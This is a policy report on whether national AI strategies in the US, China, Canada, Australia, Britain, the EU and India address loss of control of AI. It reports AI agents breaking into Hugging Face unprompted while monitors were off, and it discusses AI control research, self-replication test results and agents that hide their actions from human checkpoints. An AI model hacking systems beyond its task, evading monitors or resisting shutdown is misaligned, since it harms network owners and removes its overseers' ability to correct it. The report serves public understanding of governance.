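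It is poor evidence about national strategies, though. Most of the documents are American, and most of those are federal proposals. The model also tends to mark a document as covering a risk when the text contains only general language about governance. The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns readers to disregard the high ranking of "governance failure" because the model applied that category poorly.

### How strong is the claim of omission?

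Before mid-2025, few national AI strategies probably gave loss of control more than a sentence or two. The evidence is moderately good for the countries that researchers have examined closely, and thin for most of the others. Britain mentioned the danger in an official document in 2021, so the stronger claim that no government has done so is false. Russia's ethics code came close to mentioning it the same year.

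The evidence that national AI strategies omit loss of control is fairly solid for the first strategies, from 2017 to 2020. India's strategy set general AI aside as distant, and Russia's mentioned it in passing. These omissions are also the least surprising, because AI systems of that period could do little outside narrow tasks.

The work of Koundouri and colleagues is the most direct evidence for the period from 2021 to May 2025. It reasonably supports the view that Australia, Canada, Israel, Japan and South Africa said little about AGI. The evidence is much weaker for the United States and China, because the team did not examine their main national plans. The team also missed Britain's 2021 strategy.

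For most of the other countries in the 56-country comparison, nobody appears to have checked and published whether the national strategy addresses loss of control. Antoine and Chalmers did not include safety among their eight themes, which is weak evidence that few governments wrote chapters on it. But they may simply have chosen the themes they wanted to compare. A better survey would not be difficult. Two people could independently read each country's current strategy, look for loss of control under any name, and record whether the government had assessed the risk, assigned it to someone and funded any work on it.

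The findings are least certain for the period since May 2025. Several governments have published new plans since then, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Antoine and Chalmers included strategies from this period but had no category that would show whether governments now take loss of control more seriously. Finding out requires reading the individual plans, starting with those of the two countries that lead in AI.

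## What do the plans of the United States and China say?

The main American AI plan includes research and testing that could help people keep control of advanced AI, but never mentions loss of control. China's economic plans focus on growth and everyday uses of AI, although a Chinese technical framework published in September 2025 warns that AI might one day compete with people for control. In the autumn of 2026, the leaders of both countries began discussing the subject with each other. None of these plans or agreements includes an estimate of how likely people are to lose control.

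### America's AI Action Plan

When Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, he revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety. In July, the White House published its own programme, *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). R Street's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America’s AI Action Plan* (2025) counts more than 90 policy goals in it. The plan's three parts cover innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security, and its introduction begins with a race for "global dominance" in AI.

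The plan never uses the terms "artificial general intelligence", "superintelligence" or "loss of control". The closest it comes to a general warning is a promise to "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks from AI".

Some of the proposed work is still relevant to the danger. The White House concedes that the inner workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood" and that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. It proposes a programme led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to study how models work inside, how to control them and how to make them withstand attacks. Researchers use the term "AI control" for methods that stop a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned and tries to get round them. The plan doesn't define the term, and its stated reason for the research is that unpredictable AI is hard to use in defence. The programme could still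 fund the right work, but its managers could also stop once the armed forces trusted the systems, which is a lower standard than knowing what goals the systems have.

The plan also puts the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed American AI safety institute, in charge of testing frontier models for national security risks. The risks it lists are mainly cyberattacks and help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. A test of hacking skill would have measured what OpenAI's agents could do to Hugging Face in July 2026, but not whether they would do it without being asked.

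The plan does better on the last two of the four questions for reading such documents than on the first two. It does not name loss of control or judge its likelihood. CAISI and DARPA are responsible for related work, but not for the danger itself. The plan recommends dozens of actions but specifies no funding amounts for them, and it creates no duties for AI developers. *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI policies, classifies the plan as applying mainly to government.

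Two other recommendations could make control harder to keep. The Defense Department is to list tasks that AI might take over and, once AI can do one of them, to move it permanently to AI as quickly as practicable. Staff would need to keep practising the task for the decision to be reversible, but the passage does not require this. The plan also encourages developers to publish models that anyone can download, but leaves the choice to them. Small companies and academic researchers benefit from such models, but a developer cannot recall one after releasing it.

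### Is the plan better than its vocabulary?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, disliked the plan's talk of a race but titled his July 2025 assessment "America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good". On this view, the actions the plan proposes matter more than its rhetoric. Research on how models work is useful even if the officials who pay for it never mention superintelligence, and leaving the subject out may make the research easier to fund.

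Anthropic also welcomed the research and testing that month, but it argued that the government should require developers to publish basic information about their safety tests, which the plan does not do. A further criticism is that governments rarely prepare for a danger they have not named. The plan adds AI to the federal procedures for responding to cyber incidents, to limit damage to critical services. After the July attack, those procedures could help a victim restore its servers, but under them nobody was responsible for judging whether the attack was an isolated failure or an early sign of something worse.

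The favourable reading depends on what the agencies did next. By September 2026 Sanger and Volz were describing the government's approach to AI risk as "the lightest possible".

### From a voluntary review to the "hoax"

In March 2026 the White House sent Congress its recommendations for a national AI law. They dealt mainly with children's safety, copyright, free speech, jobs and replacing state AI laws with a single federal standard.

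Trump issued his own AI safety rules only in June, as The Indian Express' *‘A sick conspiracy’* (2026) notes. His executive order lets developers voluntarily submit new frontier models for a 30-day safety review. Sanger and Volz point out that the review does not cover open-source models.

After the Hugging Face attack, more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter calling on companies to slow down and on the government to step in. The letter deliberately echoed Albert Einstein's warning to President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer, resigned publicly in September and accused the leading labs of professing deep concern while still speeding ahead.

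On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a global slowdown. He feared that in six to 12 months a swarm of agents like OpenAI's "could be capable of taking over the entire internet", according to Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres*. He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars or more. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, supported him and asked the government to help with international coordination.

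Trump replied on September 14 that AI taking over the world was "a HOAX" and that the only guardrail it needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The same day he called Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference, and told him, "The robots will not be taking over," as quoted in Financial Express' *‘Fear plays into China’s hands’* (2026).

This went further than the Action Plan, because the president had heard the warning and rejected it. The government may have left the danger out of the plan because it had not considered it.

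Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. He meant to criticize their business sense, but their call for regulation is also a reason to take them seriously, since people seldom exaggerate a danger when doing so could hurt them. The usual objection is that strict rules can protect big companies from smaller rivals. David Sacks, who signed the Action Plan as Trump's AI adviser, dismissed Coxon's warnings as a media operation meant to bring about onerous regulation. Self-interest might explain the motives of some executives, but it explains much less about 1,300 computer scientists, many of whom would gain nothing from such rules.

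Some officials wanted to do more about AI safety but did not want to cross the president, so their silence is poor evidence that they thought the risk was small. Michael Garcia, who left the federal cybersecurity agency in June, told Sanger and Volz that there was "a fear of getting ahead of the president".

### Renaming AI "Super Intelligence"

Two weeks after the hoax remark, on September 29, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI, in official documents. The order, reprinted in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, celebrates the technology's "limitless opportunities". The newspaper says the change was meant to improve AI's reputation when 71% of Americans in one poll wanted stricter guardrails.

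The order defines "Super Intelligence" as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*. The usual legal definition covers machine-based systems, such as spam filters, that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people. The order therefore does not concern superintelligence in the researchers' sense.

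This makes American documents harder to search. Until September, the word "superintelligence" in a federal strategy would have strongly suggested that somebody had thought about AI more capable than people. The White House now uses it to describe America.gov, a website that answers questions about government services. The order also leaves officials without a distinct word for AI that far exceeds human ability. It gave Trump's science adviser 60 days, until November 28, to propose a definition for Congress to put into law. That definition would restore the distinction if it replaced the existing wording with one based on what a system can do.

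### The White House Accord

Trump and the heads of six companies (Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI) also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which comes much closer than the order to addressing loss of control. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its main passages. Each company promises to monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of its models during training and use, and to ensure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

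That is a fair description of what happened in July, and it appears above the signature of a president who had called such fears a hoax two weeks earlier. The accord then adds three more layers of oversight:

- An internal team checks that the company's controls and monitoring work as intended.
- An independent auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

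The internal team might have helped at OpenAI, where the monitors that read the agents' reasoning were off during the July tests. Someone whose job was to confirm that monitoring worked would have had a good chance of noticing that they were off.

The accord is voluntary, however. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the agreement does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or specify a testing method. Two companies could both keep their promises even if one was examined far more thoroughly than the other. The companies are to meet regularly to agree on standards, and they accept in the text that "it may make sense" to turn these steps into law later. Microsoft, which two weeks earlier had published its own code of conduct for keeping humans in control, did not sign.

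### Has Washington stopped leaving the danger out?

In October Trump announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to the Washington Examiner. Depending on its duties and staff, it could become the responsible body that the Action Plan lacked.

Trump's own language changed in November. Early in the month he told Reuters that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On November 19 Bloomberg reported that he had told foreign leaders he opposed "any form of robust regulation". A day later he said of super intelligence, "Problem is, it may be too super", and announced that he and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, would create "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what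 these guardrails would be, when they would be negotiated or how they would apply.

American leaders now mention the danger in their statements and agreements, but they have taken little action so far. The accord names part of the problem and makes companies responsible for it. No federal step in this period assesses how likely a loss of control is or requires companies to do anything about it. The government can act forcefully, as it did earlier in the year when it temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models, but a single ban gives other developers little idea of what standard they have to meet.

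### China's economic plans

China's central government, the State Council, published its plan for a new generation of AI in July 2017. It wanted China to catch up with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The State Council also told officials to concentrate on the risks to jobs in the near term and to social ethics in the long term.

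China's plan calls for AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable". "Controllable" is a common term in Chinese technology policy. It often means that the authorities can supervise a technology, or that the country can use it without depending on foreign suppliers, so the plan probably isn't referring to loss of control. A system could be controllable in both ways and still resist its developers.

The "AI Plus" initiative, which the State Council launched in August 2025, promotes the use of AI almost everywhere, from factories and laboratories to shops, schools and government offices. Its main targets are for adoption, with AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% of their potential use in key sectors by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The passage on safety mentions models whose workings nobody can inspect, false outputs and discrimination. It also calls for a system of monitoring,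 early warning and emergency response, which officials could extend to runaway agents.

In its recommendations for China's current five-year plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, the Communist Party called for the full rollout of AI Plus and for China to take the lead in industrial uses of AI. It also asked for better AI laws and ethical rules, and listed AI among the new fields in which the country must strengthen its national security. Like the American plan, these recommendations allow for work on loss of control but do not mention it.

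The adoption targets could add to the risk of gradual loss of control, in which people come to depend on AI too heavily to switch it off. A government can therefore increase this risk even if it has no interest in superintelligence.

### A Chinese framework that names the danger

The *AI Safety Governance Framework* is much more direct. A national committee on cybersecurity standards, known as TC260, published the first version in September 2024 and version 2.0 a year later, under the guidance of China's internet regulator. The first version warned that AI might one day acquire outside resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to take control from humans. Version 2.0 made preventing loss of control one of its basic principles and described it as a threat to human survival and development. It recommends that people keep the power to make final decisions and intervene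 in an emergency.

This is close to the argument about instrumental convergence, but the framework links the danger to AI becoming self-aware. An agent that has a goal and can plan could gather resources or avoid being switched off without self-awareness. An official who waited for signs of self-awareness could miss earlier warnings, such as the July attack.

The committee also uses the Chinese term for "loss of control" more broadly, to include the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, which most Western writing would call misuse. Searching for the phrase in Chinese documents can therefore exaggerate how often they discuss AI escaping its developers' control, just as searching for "superintelligence" now does in American documents.

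The framework describes the danger of losing control more plainly than anything the US government has published. It sets out how to grade risks by what a system is used for, how intelligent it is and how widely it is used, but does not estimate how likely loss of control is. It divides responsibility among developers, service providers and users, none of whom is legally required to follow it. It may still have more influence than its voluntary status suggests, because the same committee writes the technical standards that Chinese regulators use to decide whether a chatbot may go on the market.

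The framework and the economic plans also have different readers. Provincial officials and state companies organise their work around the targets in AI Plus, which reward them for deploying more agents. They have no comparable incentive to limit what the agents can do.

### Is Beijing racing to AGI?

American officials often justify their plans by pointing to a race with China, so it matters whether China is trying to build AGI first. Its main economic documents suggest that it has other priorities. AI Plus sets targets for adopting AI, but none for reaching human-level or superhuman AI. At a meeting of the Party's leadership in April 2025, Xi called for AI development to focus on applications and warned that the technology brings unprecedented risks.

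China's limited access to chips supports the same conclusion. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China had ordered few of the H200 chips it was allowed to buy, and that its own chip industry was probably "many years behind", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Bessent has an interest in presenting American export controls as a success. A chip shortage is also weaker evidence of China's aims than of its capabilities.

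Other evidence suggests that China is pursuing AGI. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to the development of general AI and its risks. The next month, the city of Beijing published measures to promote general AI. Researchers at CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, argued in 2025 that China was pursuing AGI by a different route, with state-backed institutes in Wuhan working on AI that learns by acting in the physical world. DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies, says it aims to build AGI, and the head of Alibaba has spoken of going beyond AGI to superintelligence.

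Much of this evidence concerns companies and local governments, which often have bolder aims than the central authorities. The Chinese phrase for "general AI" is also ambiguous, because officials sometimes use it for general-purpose models such as chatbots. The evidence fits a government that puts applications first and wants to keep its chances of reaching AGI. It only weakly supports the idea of an all-out national race. It also doesn't show that China is safe from losing control of AI, since a company that built AGI without the state's encouragement could still lose control of it.

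### The US–China dialogue

Trump and Xi agreed in Washington in September 2026 to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the two leaders had agreed to use the new term, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The Chinese government's account, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls them the "AI Dialogue". Exame's *EUA e China criam canal de comunicação para incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Chinese state media confirmed the American wording, but the announcement by the state news agency Xinhua, *Urgent* (2026), uses only "AI". The talks are about AI in general, despite the American title.

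Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng lead the AI dialogue as part of the two countries' trade negotiations. The first session had taken place by late September, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Both men have direct access to their leaders, which should help in an emergency. Neither runs an agency that tests AI models, so others will have to do the technical work.

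The two presidents described their aims differently. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed. Xi said at the White House during the visit that AI must always stay under human control. About two weeks after Trump dismissed the idea of loss of control, Bessent, a member of his cabinet, clearly referred to it. Bessent said the talks could cover responses to uncontrollable autonomous agents, as well as the spread of cyber and biological weapons to groups outside government, according to Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

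On November 10 Bessent added that he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. Sharing test methods is one of the easier forms of cooperation between rivals, because a government can explain how it tests a model for deception without revealing how to build the model. Sharing tests of hacking or weapons design is harder, because an opponent can learn from the method what to aim for.

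At their next meeting, in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Bessent said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a broader Chinese account, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to ensure that AI remains under human control. Joe Biden and Xi had agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, so the new understanding covers far more decisions. But an officer may contribute very little if he has 30 seconds to approve a plan that no human understands. The agreement also doesn't cover an AI agent that escapes from a company's test network, because no military decision is involved.

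The incident channel would be more useful in such a case, but its rules are still unclear. The White House gave no starting date, and neither side has explained which incidents count or what information they would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). After the July break-in, OpenAI took about a week to discover that its own agents were responsible. Washington could not have warned Beijing during that week unless it had learned this from another source, and a Chinese company under attack might have mistaken the agents for American government hackers. The channel can prevent such misunderstandings only if developers must report incidents quickly to their own governments, which the September agreement does not require.

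## What do the plans of other countries say?

Most of the other plans do not mention loss of control, although several of those governments fund work on it. The main exception is India's 2025 guidelines, which list loss of control among the risks of AI. Australia's plan treats artificial general intelligence as a threat for its security agencies to handle. Canada's 2026 strategy does not contain the terms "loss of control" or "artificial general intelligence", even though two of the scientists it celebrates want a ban on superintelligence.

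### Canada's "AI for All"

*Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Government of Canada, 2026), published on June 4, 2026 and subtitled "AI for All", is mainly a plan to get people to use AI. The government wants the share of businesses that use it to rise from 12% to 60% by 2034, and promises every post-secondary student access to an AI agent. The government calls trust "the north star of this strategy", reasoning that people will not adopt a technology they distrust.

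The first of the strategy's six pillars is about protection. The government promises stronger privacy law, online safety rules for children, legal tools against deepfakes, and measures to keep AI-made misinformation out of elections. It gives the Canadian AI Safety Institute C$50 million to track emerging risks, do technical research and evaluate models. It also promises to work with frontier AI companies and other countries against "cyber and national security threats from advanced AI systems".

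Officials could interpret the last two commitments broadly enough to cover loss of control. The institute could test whether models resist being shut down, and an agent that breaks into a hospital network is a cyber threat even if no criminal sent it. But the government probably had hacking in mind. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos, from the public because of cybersecurity dangers. Global News' *Canada's AI minister says Anthropic withholding Mythos is 'responsible'* (2026) reports that the minister, Evan Solomon, met the company the following week and called its plan to give defenders early access "the responsible path".

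The strategy does not specify how many years the C$50 million covers. The government gives the same amount to a programme that helps artists and other creators use AI. Four programmes that help businesses adopt AI, rent computing power or grow are together worth C$2.2 billion, 44 times as much. This comparison can mislead, because testing a model costs far less than building a data centre. A more serious gap is that nobody has told the institute to study loss of control. It could spend all the money on other risks and still meet the strategy's requirements.

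### Safety as an industry

The later pillars do not mention AGI, superintelligence or loss of control either. The closest passage, in the fifth pillar on building up Canadian companies, features LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025 to build AI that could oversee the leading labs' agents. The government writes that LawZero puts Canada at the centre of efforts to keep increasingly capable AI "aligned with human interests".

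This describes the problem of misalignment without using the term. But the passage is in a chapter on industrial policy, where the government hopes that Canadian safety research, "scaled commercially", will lead the world. A reader learns that Canada has a promising safety laboratory, but not what might happen if nobody solves the problem it is working on.

The government also praises Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton as two of the "godfathers of AI". Both men signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, according to BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call*. The strategy does not mention their warnings.

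The government promises to keep a "human in the loop" for meaningful decisions in public services, which could help prevent gradual loss of control. It makes no similar promise for the businesses it wants to adopt AI.

### Is public fear a literacy problem?

The Canadian government reports that half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity. It also cites a study of 47 countries in which Canada ranked 44th for AI training and literacy and 42nd for trust in AI. It concludes that low literacy and low trust are "the binding constraints" on adoption, and responds with free courses, teaching kits and library programmes.

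Some of this is sensible, since fewer than a quarter of Canadians have had any AI training, and people who have never used a technology may fear the wrong things about it. But Bengio and Hinton are among the most AI-literate people alive, and they are more worried than most. In The Walrus' *Canada Finally Has a National AI Strategy. Experts Hate It* (2026), Danica Pawlick-Potts, a researcher at York University, objected that the government tries to cure dissent with literacy instead of understanding it. In the same article, Vass Bednar, who runs a Canadian policy institute, compared AI with air travel. Bednar is no aviation expert but trusts planes because the authorities regulate them and they arrive where they should.

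Someone who calls AI a threat to humanity may be thinking of unemployment, fake news or autonomous weapons, so the poll result does not show that half the country fears losing control of AI. The government could have asked a follow-up question to find out whether courses, labour policy or safety research was the best response.

### What Parliament heard

Canadian lawmakers heard detailed warnings about superintelligence months before the strategy came out. On February 2, 2026, three witnesses appeared before the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics, which was studying AI regulation. The committee's *Evidence, Number 025* (2026) contains their statements.

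David Krueger, a machine learning professor, said superintelligence was about five years away if nobody acted. He believed slowing or pausing AI development should be every country's top foreign policy priority. He suggested that governments could, if necessary, get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them, because only a few companies supply them.

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, asked Canada to adopt the conditional ban on superintelligence from the 2025 call, which his institute had launched. He also wanted clearer liability, with users responsible for AI systems they meaningfully control and developers sharing the responsibility where control is inadequate. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, complained that Canada had "less regulation on AI than on sandwiches". He proposed requiring AI companies to prove their products safe before selling them,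 as drug companies must.

If Krueger is right that tests cannot establish safety, Tegmark's proposal to require proof of safety by law would in practice ban the most capable general-purpose models. Krueger and Aguirre would welcome that result, but it would be a serious drawback for a government that wants most businesses to use AI. Aguirre answered that companies could still build single-purpose tools, such as those that detect cancer or predict how proteins fold, because a tester can check whether such a tool does its job. He thinks these tools would also sell better, since distrust is the main barrier to adoption.

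The hearing is good evidence that MPs knew about the concern but much weaker evidence of what experts in general believe. Two of the three witnesses came from the same campaigning organisation, and all three agreed. When Linda Lapointe, a Liberal MP, asked whether women in the field saw the risks differently, Krueger named several who share his concerns but acknowledged that researchers hold a range of views.

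In January, another witness urged the same committee to start preparing for what the leading labs are building. The AI entrepreneur Connor Leahy asked a House of Commons committee for Canada to publicly recognise superintelligence as a security threat that could cause human extinction. He also called for an international ban that would restrict earlier steps, such as recursive self-improvement. In April, a witness urged a Senate committee to support a ban, according to The Wire Report's *Feds must ban development of superintelligence to prevent democratic erosion* (2026).

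The government could have met Leahy's request for recognition with one sentence in the strategy. Solomon could have responded when he appeared before the ethics committee three days after Krueger. His opening statement, printed in the committee's *Evidence, Number 026* (2026), was about infrastructure, skills, privacy and trust. He said the safety institute focuses on "the real risks" of advanced AI but did not mention superintelligence.

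### The lawmakers' statement

Some Canadian lawmakers have gone much further than their government by supporting the *Campaign Statement* from ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence. The statement warns of AI that can "escape human oversight". Its supporters want Canada to treat protection from superintelligence as a national security priority and to negotiate an international ban with a way to verify that countries comply.

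ControlAI lists 13 supporters from the House of Commons and the Senate, including Liberals and Conservatives. One of them, Martin Champoux, signed for all the Bloc Québécois MPs. The list also includes former Liberal cabinet ministers Steven Guilbeault and Jonathan Wilkinson. The statement describes many AI systems as benign, so a lawmaker can support both the ban and the government's plans for adoption.

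Most of the 343 MPs have not signed, and the list partly reflects effective lobbying. ControlAI reports that one of its staff briefed 34 Canadian lawmakers in February 2026 alone. Politicians who have heard the case mainly from one side may not have heard the best objections. Even so, support from rival parties makes the concern harder to dismiss as fringe.

### Critics with other priorities

Within a day of the strategy's release, The Walrus asked people from universities, industry and civil society for their reactions. The responses, from the strategy's best-known critics, were about human rights, privacy, Indigenous sovereignty, the environment and the power of large technology companies. Cynthia Khoo, a technology lawyer, pointed out that the term "human rights" never appears in the strategy. None of the critics warned about loss of control or complained that the strategy left out superintelligence.

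Reporting on Canada's AI strategy shows a similar pattern. Osman (2026), in *AI strategy includes few measures to head off harms, critics warn*, reports that Taylor Owen, a member of the government's own AI task force, called it "an AI adoption strategy". Canada's largest union asked how the government would keep companies from replacing workers with bots. Child safety had become urgent because a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February, and reporters later revealed that the shooter had exchanged troubling messages with ChatGPT.

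These critics study or represent people whom AI already affects, so their silence on loss of control does not mean they examined the case for it and rejected it. One of their main complaints is also relevant to loss of control. Blair Attard-Frost, a political scientist at the University of Alberta, told The Walrus that the strategy's rules are largely voluntary. In Attard-Frost's reading, certification and other checks appear to be optional for companies, and the government does not have to publish the results of its safety investigations. A law requiring disclosure would help people investigate both a biased hiring tool and an agent that had escaped from a test.

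### Canada after the Hugging Face attack

The Canadian government began to discuss loss of control more openly in September 2026, though not immediately. On September 9, Solomon responded to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic over safety fears by saying that such warnings were not new and pointing to measures in privacy legislation (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says solutions exist after Anthropic researcher quits over safety fears*). A privacy law can limit how companies use personal data, but it would not stop an agent from breaking out of a test environment.

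A week later, someone at a conference in Montreal asked Solomon whether AI poses an existential risk. He replied, "We take all the risks seriously." CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026) reports that the same day he announced up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany for LawZero. Canada's share, C$150 million according to Karadeglija's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026), is three times what the strategy gave the safety institute.

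The LawZero funding is Canada's largest known commitment to the problem. If the project succeeds, companies and governments elsewhere could use its AI to supervise agents. But the funding commits a large sum to one laboratory's unproven approach, and it does not provide the government with staff who can detect or respond to a runaway agent. Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, the AI company that appears beside LawZero in the strategy, is openly sceptical of the more alarming forecasts. He told the same conference that estimates of the chance of human extinction were a "gut vibe check".

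On September 22 Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said that concerns about frontier models "slipping out of control" were real but not new. His strategy had left out this danger three months earlier. He was discussing a proposed international "technology stability board", which would test models before release to make sure they do what they are supposed to do, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*.

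In October Prime Minister Mark Carney appointed a 13-member advisory council that includes Bengio and Gillian Hadfield, a specialist in AI governance. Its tasks range from speeding up adoption to making AI safer, according to *Prime Minister Carney launches new National Council on Artificial Intelligence* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026). The council can raise loss of control with the prime minister, but ministers and departments remain responsible for policy, and none of them has a specific duty to prepare for it.

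Canada can do little alone about what American and Chinese companies build. At a private meeting in Ottawa in June, a policy adviser said that if Carney called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen". BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports that participants wanted countries such as Canada to join forces instead. That is a reason to seek allies, but Canada can still decide who would disconnect its own hospitals and power companies from an AI system that was attacking them.

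### Australia leaves AGI to its security agencies

Australia's plan is vaguer than Canada's about most dangers but more direct about AGI. The *National AI Plan* (Australian Government Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) came out in December 2025, a few months after the survey in which 93% of experts called the country's measures against loss of control inadequate. The plan's three goals are to capture the opportunities of AI, spread the benefits and keep Australians safe.

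In a passage on international cooperation, the department writes that security agencies are working with foreign partners on emerging threats, "such as the future prospect of AI systems achieving Artificial General Intelligence". Few national AI plans describe AGI itself as a threat or identify who is dealing with it. But the department does not explain the threat, which could be an AI system that people cannot control or a hostile government that builds AGI first. Those dangers require different preparations.

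The public cannot easily find out which one the agencies have in mind. According to a notice at the front of Australia's plan, the plan "remains distinct from" the AI work of the defence, intelligence and police agencies. Australia may therefore have a serious but secret assessment of loss of control, or it may have very little, and readers cannot tell which from the plan.

The plan also creates an AI Safety Institute, to which the government has committed A$29.9 million. That is a little over one Australian dollar per resident, and Canada's C$50 million is a little over one Canadian dollar per resident. The institute will look at two kinds of problem:

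- **Upstream risks** come from what a model can do and how its developers trained it. A model that can copy itself to other computers would be an example.
- **Downstream harms** are the effects on people once someone uses the system, such as a fake sexual image or an unfair decision about a loan.

Loss of control would start as an upstream risk, so it fits the institute's job well. But the institute will only test models, share information and give advice. The government leaves enforcement to existing regulators, each with its own area, such as medical devices, banking or online safety. This works for a faulty diagnostic tool, because the medical regulator can take it off the market. An agent that escapes from a foreign company and spreads through Australian networks belongs to no single area, so several regulators might reasonably expect another to act.

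The government would use its general crisis management framework for a major AI incident. It promises to consider how that framework applies to AI so that officials know their roles. This is useful because many decisions in an AI emergency, such as whom to inform and which services to protect first, also come up in floods and cyberattacks. Unlike a flood, however, an AI could copy itself to a new location when the authorities respond, so officials would need to practise for an AI incident separately.

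### Britain's institute does more than its plan

In January 2025 the British government published the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, which the technology investor Matt Clifford had written for it, and accepted all 50 of its recommendations. The plan is mostly about growth, and calls for 20 times as much public computing capacity by 2030, special zones for data centres and much wider use of AI in public services. It does not repeat the 2021 strategy's warning about AGI, but it recommends that the government keep supporting and expanding the AI Safety Institute.

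A month later, the government renamed that body the AI Security Institute. In its announcement, the government stressed weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse images, and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Someone who read only the announcement might have concluded that loss of control was no longer a priority.

In July 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, initially with £15 million, to fund research on keeping AI systems under human control. Canada's safety institute is one of the partners. The UK institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that December, reports that the best models' success rate in tests of skills needed for self-replication rose from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025. The tests were simplified, and a model would find it much harder to spread across real networks whose owners were trying to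 stop it. But the tests do measure one of the abilities that a lasting loss of control would require.

Britain's main AI plan does not mention the danger, but the country has a public institute that studies it directly. The institute can test models before release only if companies cooperate. In a separate ControlAI statement, more than 100 British parliamentarians ask the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful AI systems, a milder request than the ban that ControlAI's Canadian supporters want.

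### The European Union builds capacity and leaves the danger to its law

The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan*, from April 2025, is also about catching up. The Commission wants to raise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for up to five "gigafactories", data centres for training very large models, each with about 100,000 advanced chips. It also promises to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act.

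The EU's plan has no programme for loss of control. This matters less than in Canada, because the EU already covers the danger in the code of practice under the AI Act, whereas Canada's attempt at a general AI law failed. But gigafactories could allow European companies to train their own frontier models, and the EU would then have to worry about losing control of systems built on its own territory as well as imported ones.

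The Commission's public position, like Canada's, has shifted since the Hugging Face attack. In September 2026 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, said that Europe wanted to work with Canada, Britain and others on model evaluation, verification and early warning, according to CityNews. She also planned to invite the leading labs to discuss how Europe could support their efforts to slow development.

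### India and South Korea name the risk

India published its *AI Governance Guidelines* in November 2025, seven years after its first strategy described general AI as "a long way off". The guidelines list loss of control among risks such as malicious use, discrimination and threats to national security. They recommend human oversight at critical points. They suggest automatic limits for systems that act too fast for people to check each decision, as in automated trading.

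These measures suit a system that makes mistakes, but they would be less reliable against a capable agent that hides what it is doing, because a person at a checkpoint can judge only the information they receive. The guidelines are also voluntary, and the government concluded that India did not need a separate AI law for now. It proposed a central group to coordinate policy across ministries and gave its new AI safety institute a role in research and testing. Neither body is specifically responsible for loss of control.

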